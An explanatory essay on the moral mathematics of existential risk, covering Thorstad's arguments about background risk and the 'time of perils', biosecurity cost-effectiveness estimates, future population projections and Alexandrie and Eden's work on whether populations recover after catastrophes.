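Suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20% in every century, the cut is two percentage points. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of life on average, this one and four more, so the gain is 2% × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 1% in every century, the cut is only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth 100 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century of life. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value longtermists often claim.

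Reducing existential risk can be worth much more if humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply. The table shows the value, in centuries of life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
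| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The longtermist argument therefore depends on the danger ending soon and the world being very safe afterwards. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

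Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century and total risk at one in six. Richer societies might choose to spend more on safety, but new technology may create dangers faster than that spending removes them. Some longtermists also expect advanced AI itself to end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this important possibility aside as too complicated for the paper. Anyone who finds it likely can accept the models and still think survival has astronomical value.

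Continuing risk hardly affects a case based on people alive today, because they will be dead before most of the later dangers arrive. A continuing risk of 20% per century reduces forty expected years of life to about 38, which lowers the value of saving that person by about 4%. For the longtermist, raising the continuing risk from 0.1% to 20% divides the value of survival by 200. If a programme halves the risk, people alive today gain ten times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, while in Thorstad's simple model the longtermist gains the same in both cases. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today alone, and that these arguments do little to challenge such measures.

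How much longtermist premises add can depend heavily on assumptions about future risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used survey estimates of risk to calculate the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. Their longtermist calculation put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the programme would lower biological risk in every century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) instead assumes a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that helps only in this one, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. For policymakers who discount future life-years at 5%, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate was $1,300. Comparing the lowest estimates, counting the whole future makes the programme about five times as cost-effective under Thorstad's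 assumptions, and about 10,000 times under the original ones.

High existential risk also weakens the overshoot argument. If that risk reduces the future's expected value to only a few centuries of life, the future can't justify ruinous sacrifices by the present generation. The most extreme demands come from longtermists who think humanity will be very safe if it survives the next century or two.

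The future may also contain fewer people than longtermists expect, even without a catastrophe. Many of their estimates are based on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Thorstad prefers to consider how many children people are likely to have, and cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. If births settle at 1.66 per woman, well below the level that keeps a population stable, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting all of them would raise the number of lives at stake from 8 billion to between 28 and 38 billion, about four times as many. That is less than the factor of 10 to 100 that Todd thought would lead a donor to put existential risk first.

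Projections of birth rates over many centuries are very uncertain. Groups that have large families might become a larger share of the population, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad doubts both but doesn't rule them out. He also leaves open whether digital minds, which people could copy at will, could one day outnumber humans. A longtermist who relies on a vast future population still has to say which of these developments will produce it.

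### Whether the population recovers

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone assumes that survivors would rebuild the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, question this assumption while granting that every future life counts as much as a present one. If the population never recovers, a catastrophe that kills half of humanity also halves the number of people who live later. Preventing ordinary deaths then has lasting effects too, so extinction no longer differs in kind from other losses of life.

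They imagine that governments care only about present lives and have divided their money between dangers so that the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of them. A longtermist then has to decide where to add a dollar. The answer depends on what Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio:

percentage of present and future lives lost ÷ percentage of present lives lost

For extinction the ratio is 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. A catastrophe that would kill half of humanity kills half as many people, so the last dollar spent on preventing it must lower its probability by twice as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction. If the population stays half as large for ever, the longtermist gains equally from either dollar. If the population recovers quickly, nearly all future lives are safe, so the ratio falls towards zero and preventing extinction is much better.

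Economists' models of fertility differ on whether a population recovers from a disaster. In the Malthusian model, land and other resources limit the population, so survivors have more resources each and have more children until the population recovers. But that model fits modern societies badly, since birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer. If social norms about family size determine how many children people have, survivors have as many each as they would have had without the disaster, and the population loss is permanent.

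In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can then afford more children, but they lose more pay when they take time off to raise them. With Alexandrie and Eden's choice of parameters, the second effect is larger after a disaster that kills more than about 13% of the population, and the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of long-run to initial loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. They warn against concluding more than that such cases could exist.

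The argument that population would not recover after a catastrophe is more robust for disasters that destroy buildings and machines along with people. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, and parents have no economic reason to change the size of their families. Alexandrie, summarising the published chapter, adds that if natural resources are lost in the same proportion, even the Malthusian model implies no recovery.

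The same reasoning applies to saving lives now. Alexandrie and Eden combine a bed net programme that saves a life for $5,000 with $40,000 of new capital, roughly the world average per person. For $45,000, the world gains one more person without reducing capital per person. If the population stays larger by the same proportion for ever, and the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ lives, every $100 adds about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill, using the same future population, estimated 200 million per $100 for biosecurity, about a thousandth as many. Alexandrie and Eden don't think anyone should take such numbers literally. Their calculation assumes that one model of family life holds indefinitely, even if people colonise other planets or copy their minds into computers.

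The assumption that governments have already spread their money sensibly is weaker for present policy. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments badly neglect global catastrophes even if only the lives of people alive today count. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, an extra dollar may do more good preventing extinction, whatever happens to birth rates. Spending also can't be divided neatly by the size of disaster, because better vaccines and detection lower the chance of both mild and extreme pandemics.

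If the population doesn't recover, however, longtermists have less reason to depart from a policy based on present lives. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people could permanently shrink humanity by more than half, so longtermists would no longer have much reason to move money away from preventing one. Refuges would also look less valuable, because 10,000 survivors with today's family norms would not rebuild a population of billions, and at birth rates below replacement their numbers would shrink. But nobody can test a fertility model on a disaster of that size, and people who had seen civilization end might well choose to have larger families.
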